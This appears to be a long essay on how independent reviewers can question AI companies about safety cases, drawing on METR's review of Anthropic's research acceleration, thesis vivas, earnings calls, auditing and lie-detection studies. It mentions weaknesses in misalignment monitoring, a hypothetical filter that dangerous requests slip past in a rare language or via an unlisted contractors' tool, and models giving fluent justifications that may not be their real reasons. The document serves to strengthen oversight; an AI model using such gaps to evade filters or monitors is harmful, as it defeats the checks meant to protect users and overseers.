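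METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The statistical range around that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. A slow spell at Anthropic before October 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger than it was.

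Including unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument harder to defend. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees gained access to it. An evaluator with much less access could ask the company for that date, which it could give in one line.

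#### An early warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written in August about automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises how Anthropic's policy has defined the threshold since July. The company's overall progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power. The policy now covers a speed-up short of full automation, a possibility METR had criticised the February report for overlooking.

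In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

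Both versions were defensible descriptions of an estimate just under two. But two was the threshold, so the public wording put the company on the safe side of a line it privately thought it might have crossed. Anyone with both documents could have noticed this without asking any questions. Someone with only the public one could still have asked for the central estimate and the chance that the true figure was above two. The answers would have made the August statement much harder to mistake for a clear "no".

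Three months later, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's public findings and concluded that the company had already met it.

#### What the interviews could explain

A rising line of benchmark scores shows that progress has sped up but not why, and the threshold depends on the cause. Interviews were a natural way to look for that cause. One researcher said that testing a single idea could once take up to two days, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

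METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic employees, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in keeping with its earlier doubts about the survey of 16. Cotra was more willing to take the number seriously because it roughly matched her own calculation. If computing power grows no faster than before, she reasons, research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so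 in a simple economic model their work would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. The match only weakly supports the poll, since a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change her answer a good deal.

### Evidence that readers could not see

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

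The material that METR could not describe included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were becoming more efficient. In May, METR had recommended that the company report such measures because they might give earlier warning than a staff survey. By November METR had seen estimates of this kind, but the public still had not. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing too.

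Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the same post, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the withheld details might help other laboratories speed up. This is a serious argument, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is publishing details of how to achieve it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how many of them were necessary for safety.

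METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, which makes its independence more important. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften such criticism.

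### How far the reviews can be compared

| Review | What METR could see | Whom it could question | What it found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research, Opus 4.6 | The risk report and a private supplement, with the survey questions | Anthropic's staff, through a shared Slack channel | Risk very low, but the report did not adequately support this | Only summaries of the follow-up with five employees |
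| 20 October: misalignment, models of mid-July | The internal risk report | Nobody | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited abilities | No way to investigate the weaknesses in monitoring |
| 5 November: automated research, models of mid-July and later | The private risk report and extensive internal data | About fifteen employees, in interviews | Risk low in July, but early warning threshold plausibly crossed | No trial of unreleased models, and most of the key evidence redacted |

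The reviews in the table do not show that more access leads to more worrying findings. The October review dealt with a different danger from the other two and had different authors. The May and November reviews dealt with the same danger, but between them Anthropic built much stronger models and changed its threshold, so METR could have become more worried even with the same access. The November findings also do not show that the February claim was false. A company can double its pace with a model that cannot replace a junior researcher, and METR thought that much of the early acceleration had other causes.

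The reviews also differed in effort. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, probably much more than a lightweight review of one document takes. METR may have made some of its November discoveries because it had more time to think.

The access also combined answers with documents and data, and several findings can be traced to one of these sources. METR learned about the survey's crude scale from the questionnaire, and about the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates from the private report. Its figure for the pace of progress came mostly from benchmark scores. The clearest example of something METR learned through correspondence is that Anthropic had counted an employee's missing answer as a no. Interviews probably contributed most to METR's view of why research had sped up, but the redactions hide how much of that view came from employees and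 how much from the internal data.

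## Oral examination and the thesis defence

Before a British thesis defence, called a viva, the examiners judge the written thesis. Researchers can therefore compare the examiners' verdicts before and after they question the author. METR's reviews of Anthropic seldom allow such a comparison.

### What examiners want to find out

For *A study of the PhD examination*, Houston (2018) observed ten vivas at six British universities and interviewed 43 people, including examiners, candidates and supervisors. Many examiners wanted to make sure that candidates had done their own work. One recalled an examination in which the examiners suspected that someone else had done the statistics. The candidate, who had not understood the results, admitted it when they pursued the point.

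Examiners also test understanding. In one viva that Houston observed, the thesis contained inadequate statistics, but the examiners could not tell why from the text. The candidate's answers showed that the cause was ignorance rather than haste, which made similar faults elsewhere more likely. The examiners asked for major corrections instead of the minor ones they had expected.

Examiners also ask about choices that candidates have not explained in the thesis. One examiner was unhappy with the range of sources in a thesis and wanted the candidate to account for it in the viva. An examiner cannot tell from the text alone whether a candidate rejected a missing source or had never heard of it.

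An examiner can also keep asking until the candidate has no more evidence to offer. If a biologist writes that a method works on mammals but has tried it only on mice, the examiner can find this out by asking about a second species.

A viva is a much weaker check on the data. A science examiner told Houston that a candidate could make up all the results, although it would be hard to do convincingly. Examiners do not normally repeat the experiments, so a careful fraud who understands the subject could pass.

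### The British procedure

Universities differ in the details, but a typical examination goes as follows.

1. Two examiners, one from the candidate's university and one from outside, read the thesis and assess it independently. Many write a preliminary report that predicts the result.
2. They compare their assessments and decide who will ask what.
3. They question the candidate in private. The supervisor or an independent chair may sit in, as Times Higher Education's *Do you think this is working?* explains.
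4. They agree on a verdict and write a joint report. They can pass the thesis, ask for minor or major corrections, or in rare cases fail it.

This order keeps the examiners from influencing each other's initial judgement. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took the same precaution by writing down their doubts separately before discussing them. A written prediction also makes it harder for examiners to convince themselves afterwards that they had known the answer.

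The viva's main weakness is secrecy. Stephenson and Jackson (2025), in *Student Experience of Viva*, point out that the examiners alone decide the outcome, with little outside moderation. If examiners bully a candidate or misunderstand an answer, few people will know. In the interview *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination*, Houston recommends independent chairs and suggests recording the viva as an alternative. A colleague of hers stores the recordings and listens to one only if someone later raises a problem. The same arrangement would suit a confidential examination of an AI company, which might accept a sealed recording more readily than a published transcript.

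### Defending a thesis in public

In much of continental Europe, candidates defend their theses before an audience. *Doctoral defence formats* (Lantsoght, 2022) compares 26 countries, 24 of which hold an oral defence, and finds that the defence is a formality if the university has already accepted the thesis. In the Netherlands, a committee of up to eight, in caps and gowns, follows a strict protocol, and the candidate receives the degree at the end.

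Thomson (2011), in *a convert to the european phd defence*, describes examining at one of these events. She questioned the candidate as she would have in a British viva, but everybody already knew the verdict when she and the other examiner withdrew to consider it. The examiners had sent written reports earlier, while the thesis could still be changed, and the candidate had revised it in response.

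Critics have called the public defence a form of theatre, and Lantsoght agrees that it misses the chance to examine the candidate thoroughly. Belgian universities avoid this trade-off by holding a private defence to examine the candidate and a public one to celebrate.

Some public defences have features that safety reviewers could borrow. In Sweden, an opponent examines the candidate while a separate committee of three professors watches and decides, so nobody has to rule on their own objections. The University of Oslo requires the committee's report to mention any significant objections from the audience. However, the public may not learn the reasons for a decision. Swedish committees meet in private after the defence and report only whether the candidate passed, according to Ahlberg (2016), in *Examiners' assessment criteria in dissertations and the learning outcomes of doctoral education*.

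### How often the oral part changes the result

The best-known British figures come from *Back to basics* (Jackson and Tinkler, 2001), which examined the policies of 20 universities and surveyed staff and candidates at two. Houston reports that, in this study, the viva only confirmed what the examiners already thought in 74% of cases. Examiners had told 32% of candidates their verdict at the start. Even so, only 6% of academics considered the viva totally redundant, and 12 of the 20 universities allowed examiners to fail a candidate because of it.

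In Houston's sample, the viva changed the outcome in three of ten cases, twice for the better and once for the worse. The sample is small, and several supervisors and examiners had refused to let her observe, so the vivas she saw may have gone more smoothly than most. Eleven of her interviewees estimated how much each part counted, on average giving about 80% of the weight to the thesis and 20% to the viva. Examiners relied on the viva more when the thesis had left them in doubt.

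Australian universities long examined doctoral theses without an oral defence. According to Holbrook, Bourke and colleagues in *PhD thesis examination*, two or three examiners normally sent in written reports, which were the only assessment. One examiner in Houston's study remarked that the Australian system had not fallen apart. However, Kiley argues in *Rethinking the Australian doctoral examination process* that the process did not fully match the aims of the modern doctorate, though modest changes could fix this.

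The University of South Australia made an oral defence compulsory in 2016. Alistair McCulloch, Cassandra Loeser and Rachel Bageas then compared the examiners' preliminary recommendations with the final results for 357 candidates examined between 2019 and 2023. According to Student Voice AI's *Viva results and candidate experience need separate scrutiny*, just over a third of the results changed after the preliminary recommendation, with 120 higher and 5 lower, while 232 stayed the same.

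Some of these changes may have had little to do with the candidates' answers. The University of South Australia also uses the defence to help examiners agree on a result and a single list of corrections, so a strict examiner may have given way to a lenient one.

Results can rise for a good reason, since authors can clear up misunderstandings and supply details they had cut to stay within the word limit. Anthropic's answers similarly persuaded METR to drop several objections. But examiners may also become more lenient for worse reasons. In one of Houston's cases, what had sounded like significant amendments became "minor corrections", possibly because the candidate was short of time, as AI companies often are.

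A university can tolerate an examination that mostly raises results, because an undeserved doctorate seldom does much harm. In a safety review, however, accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. An examiner of a safety case could therefore lower her confidence as soon as she hears a worrying answer, but raise it for a reassuring answer only after the company has produced a record to support it.

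The low number of downgrades does not show that questioning misses serious faults, because such faults may be rare in theses. *PhD education in a knowledge society* (Thune, Kyvik and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about 1% of candidates failed in Norway. If one thesis in a hundred had a fatal flaw that examiners missed on paper, and the viva exposed half of these flaws, it would overturn one verdict in two hundred, or about two in a study of 357 candidates. If fatal flaws are more common in safety cases than in theses, equally skilled questioning would overturn more verdicts.

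### Would two examiners reach the same verdict?

In *Examining the doctoral viva*, Poole found that staff in education departments at 16 English universities disagreed about the viva's purpose, value and reliability. One of them, whom Houston quotes, said that students could pass after both examiners had expected to fail them, or fail after both had expected to pass them. Another examiner might not have changed their mind after the same viva.

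One problem is that examiners interpret the standard differently. Houston's examiners all knew that a thesis should be original, but some put originality first and others had little interest in it. Two scientists used "novel" in nearly opposite senses, one to describe ordinary doctoral work and the other to describe something rare. Two reviewers who both judged a risk "very low" could disagree just as much about what that meant.

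Thune and colleagues surveyed the foreign examiners who had assessed Norwegian theses in 2010, and 1,159 of the 1,470 they reached replied. Among those from the United States and Canada, 26% rated the thesis's contribution to its field as excellent, compared with 9% of those from other Nordic countries. The two groups read different theses, so the gap does not directly measure disagreement between them. The North Americans may have received better theses, or they may rate work of the same quality more generously.

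Norwegian universities invite foreign examiners partly to keep standards up, but close to 60% of them already knew the candidate's supervisor, and about a quarter had seen parts of the thesis before joining the committee. People qualified to examine specialised work often know the people who do it. The same is true of AI safety, where evaluators and developers hire from the same small field.

An examiner's approval of a procedure is also weak evidence that it works. In *Assessment procedures of Norwegian PhD theses as viewed by examiners* (2013), Svein Kyvik studied how examiners from the United States, Britain and Sweden saw the Norwegian system. According to Lantsoght's summary, they tended to prefer their own country's system.

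#### Fluency, set questions and extra examiners

A viva favours people who think quickly and speak well. Poole argues that some candidates who do badly could make very perceptive observations if they had time to think. The University of South Australia tells examiners that the defence is not a test of spoken English, but a halting answer can still sound like a weak one. An engineer who runs a safeguard may never have had to explain it to a stranger, whereas an executive regularly explains things to outsiders.

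Medical schools also examine students face to face, and have tried to make these examinations more consistent by structuring them more. In a common format, each student moves through a series of stations, with a set task and usually a different examiner at each. Set tasks stop one student from getting easier questions than another, and several examiners together are less likely than one to be unusually harsh or lenient.

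A standard formula estimates the benefit of adding examiners. Let r be the reliability of one examiner's marks, meaning the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between candidates. The reliability of the average of k examiners' marks is then

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability of one examiner's marks is 0.5, half the variation in them is noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two examiners raise the reliability to 0.67 and four raise it to 0.8. But the formula assumes that the examiners' errors are independent. If they all mistake confidence for knowledge, adding more examiners like them makes a wrong verdict look better supported. Examiners should at least write down their marks before they confer, and one of them could work from a transcript, which leaves out voice and manner.

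Set questions also have a drawback, because people can predict them. Houston reports that the researcher Vernon Trafford took notes on the questions in 25 vivas and concluded that candidates could anticipate their pattern. A developer could do the same after one or two reviews. The examiner can ask every company the same opening questions, so that the answers are comparable, and base the follow-up questions on those answers.

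### When AI wrote the text

Some universities have returned to oral examination because students can now hand in coursework written by an AI model. Older clues to authorship have become less useful. One of Houston's examiners caught a plagiarist because the standard of English varied within the thesis, but a language model can easily remove that variation.

Talking to a student about an essay shows whether they understand it more reliably than whether they wrote it. A student who let a model write the essay and then studied it closely may explain it well. Questions about what the essay leaves out, such as what the student tried first and why it failed, are harder to prepare for.

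Authorship matters little to a safety reviewer, unlike at a university, where a student who understands an essay but did not write it may still have cheated. Staff at an AI company may properly use a model to draft parts of a safety case. The danger is that the draft contains a plausible step that nobody has checked, and that each person who signs it assumes somebody else did.

The examiner can pick a paragraph and ask who can defend it. If nobody can, the claim in it has no support until someone checks it. Questioning the model that drafted the paragraph is not a good substitute. The model may produce a fluent justification whether or not that was the reason for the claim, and nobody can hold the model responsible if the justification is false.

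### Whom to examine about a safety case

A doctoral candidate has to defend the whole thesis, but a safety case may have dozens of contributors, none of whom knows all of it, so the examiner has to choose which of them to question.

Universities have faced a milder version of this problem. In Norway, 77% of the theses submitted in 2010 were collections of articles, often with several authors. Thune and colleagues found that all the departments with guidelines for such theses had routines for reporting each author's contribution. In medicine, a thesis usually needed at least three papers, and the candidate had to be the main author of at least two.

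Safety cases could include a similar declaration for every claim the safety argument depends on. It would name who ran the test, who operates the safeguard and who accepted the result. It would also mark any passage that a model drafted and name who checked it. The examiner would then know whom to call. Without the declaration, the company would choose who answers, and it would probably send its best speaker.

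The first claim in the case for Larch is that a filter checks every request and stops nearly all the dangerous ones. Three people could defend it.

The signatory, who approved the safety case, knows what the company decided and what risk it was willing to accept. She may know very little about how the filter works, and that is acceptable. But she should be able to say which claims her decision depended on and what would have changed it, because otherwise her signature adds nothing to the case.

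The experimenter, who tested the filter, knows where the 5,000 test requests came from, which results looked odd and what the team had no time to try. He is the best person to ask about the evidence, but he may not be a reliable source on how the filter performs in daily use. The claim could be false even if his test was flawless, because he sent all the requests to the filter himself.

The operator, who keeps the filter running, knows about breakdowns, exemptions and changes since the test. She is usually the most valuable witness on a claim about a safeguard in use, and the least likely to be listed as an author.

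Even she may not know about the contractors' tool. Whoever built it may work in another department and never have read the safety case. An examiner should therefore end each conversation by asking who else sends requests to Larch, and should be as free to speak to those people as METR was in its review of Anthropic's pilot report.

It makes sense to question the operator first, then the experimenter, then the signatory, each alone. The examiner can then ask the signatory about anything the other two disagreed on. If the signatory went first, her account could reach the others before they spoke. For a claim about a model's abilities, where there is no safeguard to operate, the experimenter should come first. Only the signatory can answer doubts about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

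### Five questions about one claim

These questions all concern the claim about Larch's filter.

| Who answers | Question | A poor answer | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | When did the filter last stop working, and how did you find out? | "It never has," with no log to support this | The company might not notice a failure |
| Experimenter | What did the ten dangerous requests that got through have in common? | "We didn't look" | The misses could be ten accidents or one trick that works every time |
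| Experimenter | What kinds of dangerous request did you leave out of the test? | "None, it was a standard set" | Nobody has considered how far the result applies to real attackers |
| Whoever drafted or checked the claim | Why do you filter requests and not Larch's replies? | "That was in the draft" | Nobody weighed the alternative, or the person who did is somebody else |
| Signatory | What result would have stopped you from selling Larch? | "We were confident that it would pass" | The test may have had no influence on the decision |

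The question about the ten misses shows how a good score can hide a serious fault. The filter stopped 99.8% of the test requests, but if the ten it missed were all in the same rare language, an attacker who noticed this could get through every time. The experimenter could check for this in an afternoon by reading the ten requests.

An examiner who gets a poor answer should investigate before rejecting the claim. The operator may be new, or the experimenter may have forgotten a test from eight months ago. The examiner can give people a day to check and reply in writing, which also helps those who struggle to explain themselves aloud. She should keep both the spoken and written answers. If an operator says on Monday that the filter has never failed, then writes on Tuesday that it was down for a weekend in March, the correction is to the operator's credit, but it also shows that the company's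 own staff had to look up the failure.

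## How well people judge spoken answers

If an operator tells an examiner that Larch's filter has never failed, the examiner has to decide how much to trust the answer. Researchers in accounting, psychology and hiring have measured what people learn from live answers and how often they misjudge them. Questions bring out information that prepared statements leave out. But listeners are bad at telling from a speaker's manner whether an answer is true, and a conversation can even make their judgement worse.

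### What questions add to a presentation

After publishing their quarterly results, most companies listed in the United States hold a conference call. Managers give a prepared presentation and then take questions from analysts, who advise investors. In *What Makes Conference Calls Useful?* (2011), Matsumoto, Pronk and Roelofsen compared the two parts in more than 10,000 calls. Both parts added information to the press release, but the question sessions added relatively more, especially at companies that many analysts followed. When results were poor, managers said more in their presentations, but the advantage of the question session was also greater.

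Roelofsen's *The Role of Analyst Conference Calls in Capital Markets* (2010) reports an early version of this research, which measured information by counting words. Software split 10,062 transcripts where the operator opened the floor to questions. The average presentation had about 2,900 words and the average question session 4,400, of which managers spoke 2,900. The researchers then estimated each presentation's expected length from the company's habits, its results and events such as mergers. Unusually short presentations led to longer question sessions, especially where more analysts followed the company. Unusually long presentations did not shorten the question sessions, so a fixed time limit cannot explain the pattern.

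Word counts are a crude measure, since a manager can talk for ten minutes and reveal nothing. Roelofsen offers some support for using them, reporting that after longer calls analysts revised their forecasts more and made them more accurate. Share prices are also an imperfect measure, because investors may still be reacting to the presentation when the questions begin. The pattern is also weak in individual cases. Before any adjustment for circumstances, the correlation between the lengths of a company's presentations and question sessions was close to zero, at about −0.03.

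The researchers also counted financial terms and words about the future. Presentations with few financial terms led to longer question sessions, as expected. Presentations with more words about the future also led to longer sessions, although the researchers predicted the opposite. They suggest that analysts want more justification for statements they cannot yet verify. Much of a safety case consists of such statements, including predictions of how a model will behave next year and how quickly staff would notice misuse.

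A later study, which Ang (2017) summarises in *Say It Again Sam*, compared the words managers used in the two parts of a call. The more the wording differed, the more information the call produced. This fits the idea that questions help most when they move managers off their script.

Roelofsen's dissertation also suggests that managers may leave information out simply because they don't know investors want it. A direct question removes that excuse. But the dissertation finds that analysts soften their tone when the news is bad, possibly because they want to keep their access to management. METR has acknowledged a similar pressure in its work with AI companies.

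Companies also choose who answers. Lu, Matsumoto and Moon (2023), in *Straight From the Horses' Mouth*, studied 41,040 calls from 2002 to 2019. In about 28% of them, some managers, most often the heads of divisions or regions, spoke only during the questions. When a company added an unfamiliar manager of this kind, the question session became longer and the language more specific. This supports questioning the people who run a safeguard as well as the executives who signed the safety case. But analysts updated their forecasts more slowly after such calls, perhaps because they found a new speaker harder to interpret. The study compares similar companies but cannot prove that the extra manager caused either change.

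### Refusals and half-answers

In January 2021 a journalist asked a Delta Air Lines executive how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks. The executive replied, "Not a huge number, but a number," according to *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021).

In *Non-answers during conference calls* (2019 draft, published 2021), Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina tried to count the plainer refusals. Two online workers read each of 1,796 answers and marked any in which a manager refused to answer, was unable to answer or put the matter off until after the call. Research assistants settled the disagreements. The researchers then wrote search patterns for phrases such as "we do not disclose" and applied them to two million questions and answers. About 11% of the questions drew a non-answer.

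They tested the patterns on 500 marked answers they had set aside. The patterns classified 89% correctly, compared with 86% for someone who assumed that managers always answered. The published percentages imply that the patterns flagged 95 answers, of which 56 were real non-answers, and missed another 15 non-answers. This is good enough to compare thousands of calls, but an examiner who relied on the patterns to judge one engineer would often be wrong. The patterns also miss evasions without a telltale phrase, such as a fluent reply to a different question.

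Managers were less willing to answer questions about products, particularly where competition was strong. They were generally more forthcoming before raising money, but less willing to answer questions about future performance shortly before selling shares or bonds, when the risk of lawsuits is higher. AI developers compete fiercely and raise enormous sums, so even one with nothing to hide will probably refuse some questions about its methods and its next model. Investors still seem to penalize companies for evasive answers. Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* describes a study of 1.2 million answers, which found that a company's share price fell soon after its managers dodged a question.

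The form of a question may also affect how much people disclose. Overfelt reports that negative, uncertain or complicated questions drew more non-answers. Larcker suspects that people say less when they feel attacked, but analysts may ask their harshest questions about subjects that managers would avoid anyway. The American Accounting Association's *The Power of Words* gives his explanation some support, describing how asking clients about "questionable behavior" instead of "fraud" can make them more willing to disclose risks. An examiner can therefore word a hostile question in a friendly way. "Which requests don't pass through the filter?" is more likely to get a useful reply than "Why did you claim that every request passes through the filter?"

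To score less obvious evasions, someone has to compare each answer with its question. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, first tried a five-point scale, but people applied it too inconsistently. With a three-point scale, two people agreed on 89 of 100 answers. Since they would have agreed on about a third by chance, this gives a chance-corrected score of 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten of their eleven disagreements involved the middle level, for answers that discuss the subject but avoid the specific question.

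The same three levels would work for an examination of Larch's company. Suppose the question is how many requests skipped the filter last month.

| Level | Example of an answer | What the examiner does next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "About 40,000, all from the contractors' tool" | Checks the number against the logs |
| Partial | "The filter covers everything our customers use" | Asks for the number again, including requests that are not from customers |
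| Evasive | "We don't share traffic figures" | Records the refusal and asks what the company could show in confidence |

Language models can do some of this scoring. The best models that Ma and colleagues tested, which are now outdated, scored about 85 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Half the errors of the researchers' own model came from treating a direct answer as partial, often because the speaker had hedged. For example, "We do expect it to occur soon" is a proper answer to a question about whether something will still happen. Careful engineers hedge a lot, so a scorer who penalises hedging would favour less careful witnesses. The scale also does not measure truth, so the false answer "None" to the question about Larch's filter would still count as direct.

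### Questions by e-mail

Financial auditors increasingly question a client's staff by e-mail. Saiewitz and Kida (2018), in *The effects of an auditor's communication mode and professional tone*, tested whether the medium changes what people disclose. Saiewitz's 2014 dissertation of the same title gives the details. The participants were 183 business professionals with an average of nearly twelve years' experience. Each played a manager at a company whose rival might soon make its product obsolete, which would force the company to lower the stated value of its inventory. They read eighteen facts, nine suggesting that the inventory had kept its value and nine suggesting that it had not. An auditor then asked them about the inventory in an e-mail, an audio recording or a video, always in the same words.

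People who received the e-mail gave more self-serving replies, mentioning on average 0.45 more facts that helped the company than hurt it. Those who heard the recording mentioned 0.52 more facts that hurt it than helped it, and those who watched the video mentioned 0.14 more. The gap between e-mail and audio was therefore about one fact, when people mentioned only about four in total. The gap between e-mail and video was smaller and would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance in a two-sided test.

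Saiewitz suggests that choosing facts selectively takes mental effort, and that hearing or seeing the auditor leaves less attention for it. People may also feel more obliged to cooperate with someone they can see or hear. The auditor was a recording and everyone typed their reply, so the experiment tested how the question was delivered and cannot show how a real conversation would go. In a meeting, the auditor could also have asked about the missing facts.

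Tone had a weaker effect. Professionals gave more one-sided answers to a sloppily worded request, mainly when it came by e-mail. In a second experiment, 47 professionals again gave more one-sided answers to sloppy e-mails, but 33 undergraduates did not, apparently because they did not notice that the wording was unprofessional. Students may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced staff will respond.

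People who had given the auditor a one-sided account also tended to be less willing to accept a correction to the company's figures afterwards. If the same is true of AI developers, a reviewer who doesn't challenge a selective first answer may find the company harder to persuade later.

Clients surveyed in *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* said e-mail let them craft their answers more carefully to support the company's preferred position. They also expected auditors to challenge an aggressive answer more quickly in person. But writing gives people time to look things up, as Anthropic did before it corrected its answer to METR about training pressure. Asking aloud first and accepting written corrections afterwards gives people less time to craft an answer but still lets them check the facts.

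### Auditors who would rather not ask

An examination can also fail because the examiner is too uncomfortable to ask. Auditors with a year or two of experience often have to request evidence from much more senior managers, which IFAC's *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors* describes as potentially awkward or intimidating. In experiments by Bennett and Hatfield (2013), such auditors sometimes collected less evidence to avoid another meeting. Letting them ask by e-mail reduced this avoidance. About half of those who had not collected everything described their findings vaguely or inappropriately, so a supervisor reading their notes would be less likely to notice the missing evidence.

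In a survey reported in *The Role of Communication Mode in Auditor-Client Interactions* (2020), most junior auditors said they would rather deal with clients face to face than by e-mail, although they used both about equally. Someone who prefers meetings in general could still avoid the unpleasant ones.

Research described by the University of Florida (2025) found that young auditors become suspicious when clients are slow, disorganised or aggressive, but are anxious about following up. Experienced managers know this and exploit it. An evaluator's junior staff may find it just as hard to tell a famous researcher that his answer did not address the question. So a lead examiner should list beforehand which answers will require a follow-up, and check the notes against that list afterwards.

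Under both American and international auditing standards, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to establish that a control works. If a manager says that two people approve every payment, the auditor has to examine some payments, watch the approvals or repeat the check. In Larch's case, the examiner would similarly have to find out whether particular requests passed through the filter.

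### Telling lies from truth

In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying, without special aids or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Most people still think they can learn something from a nervous pause or an averted gaze.

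If one answer in ten is a lie, a listener with these success rates will disbelieve about 40 of every 100 answers, and only about five of those will be lies. An examiner who followed up only the answers that sounded dishonest would waste most of her effort and miss about half the lies. Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive even when they tell the truth. An engineer whose product launch depends on the interview may well want to be believed that badly.

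Many of these experiments used students telling lies of little consequence, and lies with more at stake might be easier to detect. Software may also detect cues in speech that people cannot. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, trained a model on recordings of question sessions from 1,039 earnings calls, 212 of which came before the company gave notice that it would file its accounts late. Given one call of each kind, the model ranked the late filer as riskier about 85% of the time on average, and 90% in its best run. When a language model applied a checklist to the words instead, the figure was only 55%.

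This result is striking, but publishing accounts late is not the same as lying. Chen and Zhang interpret the signal as evasiveness, yet session length alone gave 71%, and the model still reached 83% when they shuffled the sound within each call. Shuffling should have lowered that figure more if the model were mainly tracking how managers timed their replies. It may partly have learned how struggling companies' calls sound, including the effects of their recording equipment or the number of people on the line. Nobody has a comparable collection of recordings from AI developers whose safety claims later proved false, so an examiner could not train such a model or check its results.

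#### Holding evidence back

Other researchers have studied whether interviewers judge better when they ask better questions. In a Swedish experiment published in 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees each interview one mock suspect. Some suspects had stolen a wallet from a briefcase, and the others had handled the briefcase innocently. The interviewers had evidence against every suspect, such as fingerprints. Half the interviewers had learned to withhold this evidence, ask for a full account, and then ask specific questions whose answers it could contradict. They judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others.

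The method works because guilty and innocent people have different reasons to mention the briefcase. An innocent person who touched it will usually say so. A thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints may contradict that evidence by denying having been near the briefcase. If the interviewer reveals the fingerprints first, the thief can invent an innocent reason for them. Training also helped in a later trial with American police officers, but the trained officers were right only about two-thirds of the time.

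The examiner of Larch's company could first obtain the filter's logs, find an hour in which Larch answered more requests than the filter checked, and only then ask the operator which requests skip the filter. If the operator names the contractors' tool, the examiner has learned the cause and has some reason to trust the operator's other answers. If the operator says "none", the answer is wrong but not necessarily a lie, because the operator, unlike the thief, may never have known that any requests skip the filter. The examiner should show the operator the log and ask for an explanation before drawing any conclusion about honesty.

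#### Questions that nobody rehearsed

Liars can agree on a story beforehand, but only about the questions they expect. Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs were telling the truth and others were lying. Truthful and lying pairs both gave matching answers to the obvious opening questions, but the liars' answers matched less well when the interviewer asked where people and objects had been, or asked each person to draw the room. By comparing the answers within each pair, the researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly, and the drawings worked best.

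Even the most successful comparison put one person in five in the wrong group. Two honest people can also remember the same room differently. The mathematical protocols described earlier also depend on questions the other side cannot predict, but unlike drawings, they give exact odds of catching a cheat.

Having people draw would work well at an AI company. The examiner could ask the operator and the experimenter, in separate rooms, to sketch the route from a user's request to Larch's reply. If only one sketch shows a second entry point for contractors, she knows what to investigate. Comparing the sketches also exposes misunderstandings between teams, even when nobody is lying.

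### When an interview makes judgement worse

Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades for the coming term. The predictors always knew the other student's previous grades, which are a good guide to later ones. In some cases they also interviewed the student, asking whatever they liked. Their predictions were worse with the interview than without it.

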